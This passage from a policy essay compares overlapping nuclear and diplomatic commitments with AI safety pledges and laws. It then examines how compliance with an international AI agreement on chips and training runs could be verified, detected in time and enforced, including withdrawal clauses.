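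Kelley also thinks that a choice of observers can persuade a suspicious government to admit some of them. If only the United Nations had observed elections, a government that thought the UN was biased might have admitted no observers. Overlap can also let governments use another body when one is blocked. For example, after Russia's veto ended the joint team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria, governments could give the job to the OPCW, where no state has a veto.

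Overlap may also mean that a country loses more by breaking a commitment. Alter and Meunier summarise an argument by Christina Davis that trade negotiators keep meeting one another in different forums, so a country that breaks one agreement is trusted less in the other forums. This could apply to AI, since many of the same companies and officials attend each summit, but only if somebody raises the broken promise at the next one.

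How much extra monitors help depends on where they get their information. Suppose three monitors each have a 30% chance of catching a company that skipped a promised test. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 66%. If all three rely on the same company report, they catch the breach only when the report reveals it, so the chance stays at 30%, and ten more monitors reading the same report would not raise it. Adding one evaluator who tests the model directly, also with a 30% chance of success, would raise it to 51%.

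### How extra rules can weaken one another

Overlap also lets governments choose among rules. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) examines the ownership of seeds and plant genes, which at least five sets of international rules covered. Developing countries preferred to negotiate at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, where they had the most votes. The United States preferred trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return for stronger patents. Taking an issue to the forum where one expects the best result is called forum shopping. States also wrote rules in one forum to undermine those in another, which Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency. Negotiators facing a public deadline tended to adopt broad wording that hid their disagreements. AI summits have public deadlines too, which may help explain phrases such as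 "as appropriate".

After working around the contradictions for about a decade, governments ended the conflict over seeds by negotiating a treaty that created a shared system for the main food crops. Overlapping AI rules might improve in the same way, but AI could change a great deal in a decade.

In the collection by Alter and Meunier, Daniel Drezner argues that overlap mainly benefits powerful states. A single clear rule can serve as a focal point, a standard that everyone expects everyone else to use, so a breach is obvious. When there are several rules, each is less prominent, governments feel less bound by any one, and those with the most lawyers can best exploit the differences. In 2001, for example, the United States accepted a public-health exception to the trade rules on drug patents, but then obtained stricter patent rules in separate agreements with individual countries. Drezner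 also doubts that overlap does much to increase the damage to a state's reputation from breaking a commitment, because other research has found such damage to be smaller than scholars once believed.

Overlap can also make it unclear what counts as a breach and who should respond. In *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Raustiala (2018) point out that a government can cite one obligation it is keeping as a reason for not meeting another. Its leaders can take credit for joining an institution and later blame it for failing, while the institutions blame one another. Alter and Raustiala also see benefits, such as room to experiment and to make progress when some governments object, and conclude that overlap does not always have the same effect.

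Election monitors usually agree in Kelley's data, but governments have exploited their disagreements. Of 577 missions between 1980 and 2004, 22 endorsed an election that another mission had denounced and 34 gave an ambiguous verdict on one, together about a tenth of the total. Some governments caused such disagreements on purpose by inviting friendly observers. Before Zimbabwe's elections of 2000 and 2002, the government obstructed observers so heavily that mostly sympathetic ones remained. A government-controlled newspaper then counted 24 of 33 teams in favour of the 2002 result and argued that the minority should accept the majority's verdict.

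Such a majority rule wastes the advantage of having several monitors. If governments act only when at least two of three independent monitors report a breach, the chance of action in the earlier example falls from 66% to 22%, which is lower than with a single monitor. The rule does protect compliant companies from false accusations. If each monitor wrongly accuses a compliant company 5% of the time, at least one of the three will do so about 14% of the time, but at least two will do so less than 1% of the time. A sensible compromise would be to investigate when any monitor reports a breach, but impose a penalty only after confirming it.

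More monitors can reduce deterrence if each expects another to act. Suppose a company would gain 10 from a breach and lose 40 if penalized. A single monitor that detects 30% of breaches and secures a penalty for 90% of those creates an expected penalty of 10.8, just enough to deter the company. Three such monitors working independently detect 66% of breaches, but if they rely on each other to act and secure a penalty for only 35% of those, the expected penalty falls to 9.2, which is less than the company gains by cheating.

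### How nuclear controls came to overlap

Nuclear controls are the best example of overlap that helped. Each new layer dealt with a weakness that a particular failure had exposed.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997 after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites. South Korea brought its protocol into force in February 2004 and admitted its secret experiments that August, while preparing the wider declaration the protocol required. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used the same powers to take the samples in Iran that eventually led to the non-compliance finding of June 2025.

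But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2006, when the IAEA Board reported the country to the Security Council, and again in 2021. A state can therefore end this extra verification just when others most want to use it.

The NPT requires exporters to put safeguards on the nuclear items they sell to a state without nuclear weapons, but not to demand inspection of the buyer's other nuclear activities. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made major sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities. It also began to control goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, some of which Iraq had bought for its secret programme. These rules make a hidden bomb programme slower and more expensive, though they do not detect one directly.

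A smuggler could still work from a country outside the group. The Khan network used a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member and had weak export laws, to make centrifuge parts for Libya. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which orders all UN members to outlaw the spread of such weapons to private groups and to control sensitive exports. Unlike the NPT, it binds India, Israel and Pakistan. Pakistan passed a new export-control law that September, although exposure of the Khan network had already put it under heavy pressure to do so. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law until 2010.

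A committee reviews governments' reports on their compliance with Resolution 1540, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. It therefore relies on those reports to detect violations, much as the three monitors all rely on the same company report. The resolution mainly contributed by extending a duty to countries and people that earlier rules had not covered.

None of these layers removed the Security Council veto, so the penalty for a serious breach still usually depends on the same few governments.

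### The exemption for India

The supplier rules were the main penalty for staying outside the NPT, and India had faced them for decades. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted an American proposal to exempt India, by consensus according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell to India's inspected civilian programme despite the usual condition. India did not have to join the NPT, give up its weapons or open its military sites.

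Kimball (2008), writing for the Arms Control Association on the day of the decision, called it a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Singh (2008) welcomed it as the end of India's isolation and recognition of its good record on non-proliferation. Both had a point, because India had not spread nuclear technology as Pakistan had, but it gained a benefit that most other countries could get only by forgoing nuclear weapons.

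In return, India agreed to put more civilian reactors under inspection, follow the suppliers' export rules and continue its halt on nuclear tests. But the waiver doesn't directly mention future tests (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008). After a test, any supplier could call for consultations and stop its own sales. The penalty for testing therefore depends partly on whether suppliers would give up sales to India.

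Critics also feared that imported fuel would help India's weapons programme indirectly. Suppose a country mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors use 450, which leaves 50 for weapons. If it imports 300 tonnes for the reactors, it can use 350 tonnes of its own for weapons, even though inspectors account for every imported kilogram. Inspecting the imports alone could not prevent this. India did not necessarily use its uranium this way, and its arsenal was already growing before 2008.

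The exemption supports Drezner's argument that powerful states gain from overlap. The United States wanted a closer partnership with India, and it could change the supplier rules without asking all the members of the NPT. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group allowed this. Other suppliers disputed this, but their objection was less persuasive because they had given India an exemption.

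### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its nuclear weapons remained in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons, and in December 1994 it signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994) in Budapest with Russia, Britain and the United States.

The memorandum has six short clauses. In the first five, the three nuclear powers "reaffirm" commitments to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council, and not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. They promise to seek the Council's help only if an aggressor uses or threatens to use nuclear weapons. The sixth commits the parties to consult one another if a question arises about these commitments.

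The UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 already protected Ukraine's borders. Euromaidan Press (2014) accordingly described the political and economic assurances as little more than a repetition of general commitments. Russia repeated its promise about Ukraine's borders in a friendship treaty that both countries had ratified by the end of the 1990s. None of these texts obliged another country to defend Ukraine. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied the kind of military protection that NATO members receive.

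Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend the meeting. Russia then vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, to which Russia had made no binding promises. In 2016 the foreign minister claimed that the memorandum obliged Russia only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The first clause, on borders, plainly contradicts this claim. It is the kind of excuse that Alter and Raustiala describe, in which a government points to the one obligation it has kept.

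Grant (2014), in *The Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994*, asks whether the memorandum was legally binding or only a political statement. Courts decide this mainly from a document's wording and circumstances, and even a modest document can be binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting with Qatar bound Bahrain, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had meant to record only a political understanding. But a ruling that the memorandum was binding would have changed little for Ukraine, because Russia was already violating the UN Charter, which is certainly binding, and could veto any Security Council attempt to enforce either text.

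The Budapest Memorandum helped persuade Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons, and after 2014 it gave Ukraine's supporters another reason to help. The United States and Britain went on to impose sanctions and send military aid, but they had not promised to do either in the memorandum.

### One AI promise through successive texts

The promise to assess severe risks before releasing a model has appeared in many texts since 2023. The table shows what each one added. Most of the laws among them apply only to developers above a certain size.

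| Text | Promise or duty | New monitor | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Internal and external testing before release | None | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | "Appropriate measures" to evaluate risks before and after release | Companies' own answers to a questionnaire, from 2025 | None |
| Seoul pledge, May 2024 | Stricter: set a limit and don't release a model above it | The public, through published frameworks | None |
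| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Stricter: a detailed assessment, with a report to the regulator | The EU's AI Office | Fines or withdrawal from the market, under the AI Act |
| California law, January 2026 | Follow the company's own framework and summarise the assessment at release | State officials and protected whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | An auditor that the company hires | None |
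| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Disclose known risks and support independent evaluation "as appropriate" | A planned public repository of results | None |
| New York law, January 2027 | Similar to California's | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The wording became stricter up to the EU code, which also brought in the first regulator with the power to impose penalties. Later changes have been more mixed. The phrase "as appropriate" in the Paris text makes outside evaluation sound more optional than it did in 2023. But the same text covers models during training and internal use, which most earlier promises left out, and the repository could give outsiders evidence that does not come only from the company.

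Some new AI declarations cover different subjects from the earlier ones. The National welcomed the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, which the United Arab Emirates, the United States and eight other countries signed to protect AI supply chains and infrastructure. The week before, the Emirates had signed a declaration in Paris on protecting children from untested models. These texts may be useful, but a promise to protect a chip supply chain doesn't make anyone more likely to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

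A new commitment is most likely to help when it gives someone access to evidence they lacked, covers a developer or activity that earlier commitments missed, or gives an official the duty and means to respond. Commitments that do none of these mostly repeat earlier promises. Repetition can still be useful after a change of government or management, because it shows that the new leaders accept the old promise.

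However, repeating a commitment in weaker terms can lower the standard. In the climate surveys, a 10% pledge reduced support for a 25% cut. A company accused of breaking the Seoul pledge might similarly reply that it had met the easier terms of the Paris text. Treaty negotiators sometimes address such conflicts with a savings clause, which, as Raustiala and Victor explain, protects the rules of one agreement from those of another. AI declarations could similarly state that earlier, stricter promises still apply.

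Companies' own frameworks can also weaken one another. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. Mengesha finds that the frameworks set clear triggers for action inside each company but do little to coordinate a response between companies when prevention fails. He proposes a registry in which companies, cloud providers and governments would file plans for particular emergencies, and might lose a bond if they failed to carry them out. Participants would then know beforehand who was supposed to act, which most existing pledges do not make clear.

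### When a law takes up a company's promise

A law can make a voluntary promise enforceable without replacing it, as the AI Act does with the EU's code of practice. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the act, while one that refuses must show this another way. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine, which gives companies another reason to sign.

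California's law relies more on what companies choose to promise, because it holds each large developer to the framework that the developer wrote. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes a secret breach riskier but still allows a company to weaken its promises openly.

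The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Much of its definition of such incidents depends on physical harm or catastrophic risk, so it is doubtful whether the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified. New York's version gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of those in the bill that the state legislature originally passed.

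Illinois has a frontier-AI law too. Several state laws can be better than one if officials in each state investigate for themselves, since a company would have to satisfy all of them. But if officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany all read the same framework and the same test summary, they are like the three monitors who rely on one report. The Commission's power to test a model directly could matter more than another state's request for the same documents.

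Alter and Raustiala observe that domestic law, unlike international law, usually has an accepted way to settle conflicts between rules. A developer cannot avoid New York's law by obeying California's. But the hierarchy that settles conflicts also lets a higher authority remove one of the overlapping laws. Congress could override state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those he considered harmful.

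### Believing a promise after a broken one

Suppose half of all AI companies are reliable and keep 90% of their safety promises, while the rest are opportunists that keep 30%. Outsiders who can't tell them apart should expect a company to keep its first promise 60% of the time. If it breaks that promise, the chance that it is reliable falls from 50% to 12.5%, and the chance that it will keep a similar promise falls to 37.5%. Signing another pledge that both kinds of company would sign doesn't change these figures.

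A promise is better evidence of reliability if an opportunist would hesitate to make it. Suppose the new pledge lets outside evaluators publish whatever they find, and 80% of reliable companies but only 20% of opportunists would accept it. A company that accepts after breaking its last promise is then about 36% likely to be reliable and 52% likely to keep its word. The pledge may also change the company's conduct, because even an opportunist has less to gain from a breach that evaluators are likely to expose.

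The nuclear record supports checking whether circumstances have changed when a state makes a new commitment. Taiwan broke its 1976 promise not to separate plutonium, but its 1988 commitment was more believable because the United States had made it close the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. By contrast, North Korea's short-lived 2012 promise to pause its tests left its weapons and most of its facilities in place.

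xAI, which published its safety framework about three months late, has since signed the White House accord with its new set of dates. Another late start would not mean that it intends to ignore the accord, but its signature alone is little reason to expect it to be on time. If it hires an auditor who is free to publish criticism, that will be better evidence of its intentions than the signature was.

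## Whether cheating on an AI agreement could be detected and answered in time

A promise that outsiders can check is easier to believe, but checking protects them only if they find a breach while they can still respond. Governments have barely begun to prepare for this. The American and Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents was still not operating in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how its promise of human control over military AI would work in practice. The evidence on detection therefore consists mostly of proposals, engineers' judgements and calculations.

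### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many of the proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. These works usually justify the comparison by noting that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could cause global harm. They also list large differences: AI is software, private companies dominate its development, it changes very quickly, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

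Inspectors would also have far more items to check under an AI agreement. New START covered a few thousand warheads, while the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments could do better. Still, if 1% of the chips stayed hidden, they would fill about 20 data centres of 10,000 chips each.

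Unlike plutonium, chips emit no radiation, and most of them do ordinary commercial work. They are also only a stand-in for the trained AI models that worry people. A model can be copied without removing the original, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. Counting chips also could not show whether a person had approved a military strike.

Private companies own most of the chips and may resist inspectors, as Pfizer did when Russian officials wanted to see its plants. Inspection is easier at the manufacturing stage, because very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced ones, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three firms supply the special memory they need. Governments that supervised these companies could learn how many new chips were made, but would find it harder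 to track them after a sale. In November 2026 President Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia's chips to China, according to BusinessToday's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

Slow response is a more serious problem. The IAEA needed six years to widen its inspection powers after discovering what it had missed in Iraq. If an AI agreement took as long to correct a weakness, the correction would address technology that was several generations old.

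Hatz nevertheless thinks the comparison is useful, because it can supply concepts, show what is likely to fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. A study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China might see a pause in AI development the same way if the pause began while the United States was ahead.

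Several authors in the review say AI lacks the consensus about danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, since the Baruch Plan still failed within a few years of the bombing. Other work in the review is more hopeful. In a 2023 study, Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

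### Ways to check compliance

The simplest method is to have each country declare its AI chips and let inspectors count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this could start immediately if countries allowed it. Inspectors would visit data centres, compare the chips with the declaration and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would also track new chips from the factory. This would reveal missing or undeclared chips at the sites they visited, but a country could hide some chips before the first declaration or buy smuggled ones later.

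Inspectors might eventually be able to check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and in-person inspections as established but invasive. The remote method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret digital key, because another device could then reply in its place.

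Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement do. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If better methods allow developers to train a dangerous model with fewer chips, a violator could use a site that looks like an ordinary building. Tracking new chips would limit the problem to chips already hidden when the agreement began, which would gradually become outdated.

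**Checking what the chips do**

Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are doing. One method, similar to financial accounting, is to compare a data centre's available chip-hours with the work in its records. A centre that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours. If its records account for 6.9 million, the missing 0.3 million are too few for a forbidden training run that would take 1 million. Inspectors could test the records by repeating a random part of the declared work on computers that both countries trust. But four such centres would have 1.2 million unexplained chip-hours between them, so a violator could spread one training run across several sites.

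Visits to data centres are possible today, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they require a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The jointly trusted computers for repeating the work would have to be built first. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange enough data with outside computers to answer users' questions, but too little to join a large training run. Such limits would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

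**Devices on or near the chips**

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of hardware monitoring. Security features inside a chip could record its activity, devices on the network could read the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. Each would help show whether a data centre was doing the work it had declared. Software could then confirm that the work followed the rules without showing inspectors the company's code. This would ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting cheating and exposing secrets.

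However, both countries would have to trust the devices. A supplier might build in a hidden weakness, or a data centre's owner might tamper with the equipment or disguise forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests fitting two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. It also proposes testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device if 1,000 were compromised, and a 99% chance if 5,000 were.

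Some of these security features are already common in commercial chips, but Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Most of the other technical methods they reviewed need years of research.

**Interviews and whistleblowers**

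People can reveal things that no device would record, such as a hidden site or a new training method. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need no new technology, so governments could introduce them quickly. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance is 18%. A violator would therefore keep the group small and threaten anyone who might talk.

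The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people, yet about two decades passed before Vladimir Pasechnik's defection exposed it. Research ideas are particularly hard to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors could review the methods used on monitored chips, but could not rule out that progress was being made and used in a small secret data centre.

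Some Chinese and Western researchers are already working together on these problems. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available methods vary in maturity and that finding ones acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

### Why the time to respond might shrink

How quickly these methods must work depends on how fast a violator could gain an advantage. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates this for a leading country and a follower six months behind. The two agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research, but either could secretly restart.

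The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader's progress (diffusion). In Gan's example, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months, but their research capacity doubles only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that restarts in month 12 has the same AI models as before but twice the research capacity, so it catches up in 8.61 months. If it restarts in month 24, it needs only 5.74 months. The later the follower restarts, the less time the leader has to respond, even though its lead looks the same.

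Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a restart. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts too and the race resumes. Let x be the chance of discovery in time. Cheating is then worth

x × 1 + (1 − x) × 3.2.

This equals 2.5 when x is about 32%, so compliance is the better choice whenever x is higher. The condition is the usual one for deterrence, with a deadline added.

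If monitoring finds violations at an average rate of m per month, the chance of finding one within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). To reach 32%, m × w must be 0.383, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept m above 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it gained from the agreement.

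These figures come from assumed inputs in one working paper, and Gan does not offer them as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The date depends heavily on those inputs.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
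| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Never possible |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| Full-speed development to the most advanced AI takes 36 months, instead of 18 | 19.1 |

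(At month 31.8 the calculation stops, because the pause would end before a secret restart could succeed.)

The window shrinks because computing power grows and the follower can use it for its own research. The same equations imply that the window would stop shrinking if the agreement also froze the number of chips. This is a good reason to limit chip production as well as training, although chip makers and their customers would resist it. Without such a limit, long pauses look difficult. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, but in Gan's basic example the pause fails in less than 20 months.

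The result also assumes that overtaking a paused leader would be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during the pause, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to develop the most advanced AI. The follower would therefore gain much less by cheating unless a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for an attack.

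Gan's calculation leaves out false alarms, which could make a government restart when nobody had cheated. It also doesn't count, as a drawback of monitoring, the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. Both omissions make an agreement look easier than it would be.

**Deterring a breach and preventing one**

A 32% chance of detection may be enough to deter a calculating government, but 68% of actual attempts would go undetected. Reducing that share to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. By Gan's figures, this would cost each country 5.2 at the start of the pause, when the agreement is worth only 1.5. A government that wanted to be nearly certain of catching a violation would therefore refuse the deal unless monitoring became much cheaper.

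Several weak methods could together provide a 32% chance of finding a violation in time. Baker and colleagues describe six methods (three kinds of hardware monitoring, plus whistleblowers, interviews and spying). If each had an independent 10% chance of finding a violation in time, the combined chance would be 47%. But monitoring devices on declared chips may not help find a hidden data centre, and the other three methods would give a combined chance of 27%, which is below 32%.

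The threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan assumes that a race would be dangerous but still better than waiting while the other side advanced. In the scenario behind the example, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With that figure, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

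Other penalties could help. Suppose a government caught cheating was certain to face sanctions that lowered its payoff by a further 1.0. In an extension of Gan's calculation, the necessary chance of detection would fall from 32% to 22% and the critical window would shrink to about 4.4 months, so cooperation could hold until roughly month 30. A credible penalty could therefore extend the agreement nearly as much as halving the cost of monitoring.

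### Leaving an agreement

A country can also restart legally by withdrawing from the agreement first. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months' notice, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys withdrawal clauses in these and other treaties, although its appendix mistakenly gives the NPT's notice period as six months.

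Finke proposes a five-year limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. A member could leave early because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal in case a country outside the agreement tried to catch up. If that country obtained enough chips to match the leaders, it would still have to build a data centre, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A member that gave notice when construction began could resume its own development by the time it ended. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

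A longer notice period can make honest members less safe, because a country may have restarted before it announces its withdrawal. Suppose the follower in Gan's example secretly restarts in month 24 and announces its withdrawal two months later. It will catch up 3.74 months after the announcement. If the leader has to respect the pause until a four-month notice period ends, the follower will overtake it about a week before then. With the NPT's three-month period, the leader could restart about three weeks before the follower was due to catch up.

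The agreement could avoid this by requiring the departing country to accept inspections until its notice expired, while letting the others prepare to restart as soon as they received it. Four months would then be a useful warning if the departing country had been complying, because the others could prepare before it resumed work. The text should also specify how the notice period is counted if a country suspends its withdrawal. North Korea, after suspending an earlier withdrawal, claimed in 2003 that only one day of its notice period remained.

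### Which lessons carry over

Large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide, so an agreement on very large training runs could use inspection much as New START did. Research on better training methods is easier to hide, like work in a germ laboratory, so a ban on certain kinds of research would have many of the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention. If dangerous models come to need far fewer chips, even the limit on training runs will become hard to check.

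Strict monitoring of declared data centres could also push a violator towards undeclared ones, much as North Korea turned to enrichment during its plutonium freeze. Inspectors should therefore reserve some staff and money for looking outside declared sites.

Governments took more than a decade to respond to North Korea and to Russia's suspected missile tests. That would be too slow for an AI agreement, because even the longest window in Gan's basic example is one year. Responding would be easier in one way, since a government can restart its own country's AI development without asking the Security Council. But that only restores the balance, and a government that believed its own warnings about the danger might hesitate to do it. Sanctions would still need other countries' help, so members should agree on them before anyone cheats.

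Iraq deceived the IAEA but had not yet built a bomb, so the agency had a chance to improve its inspections. Inspectors for an AI agreement might not get a second chance, so they would need tested methods from the start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests trying these methods first on exported chips, where governments already have a reason to know who has the chips and how they are used.
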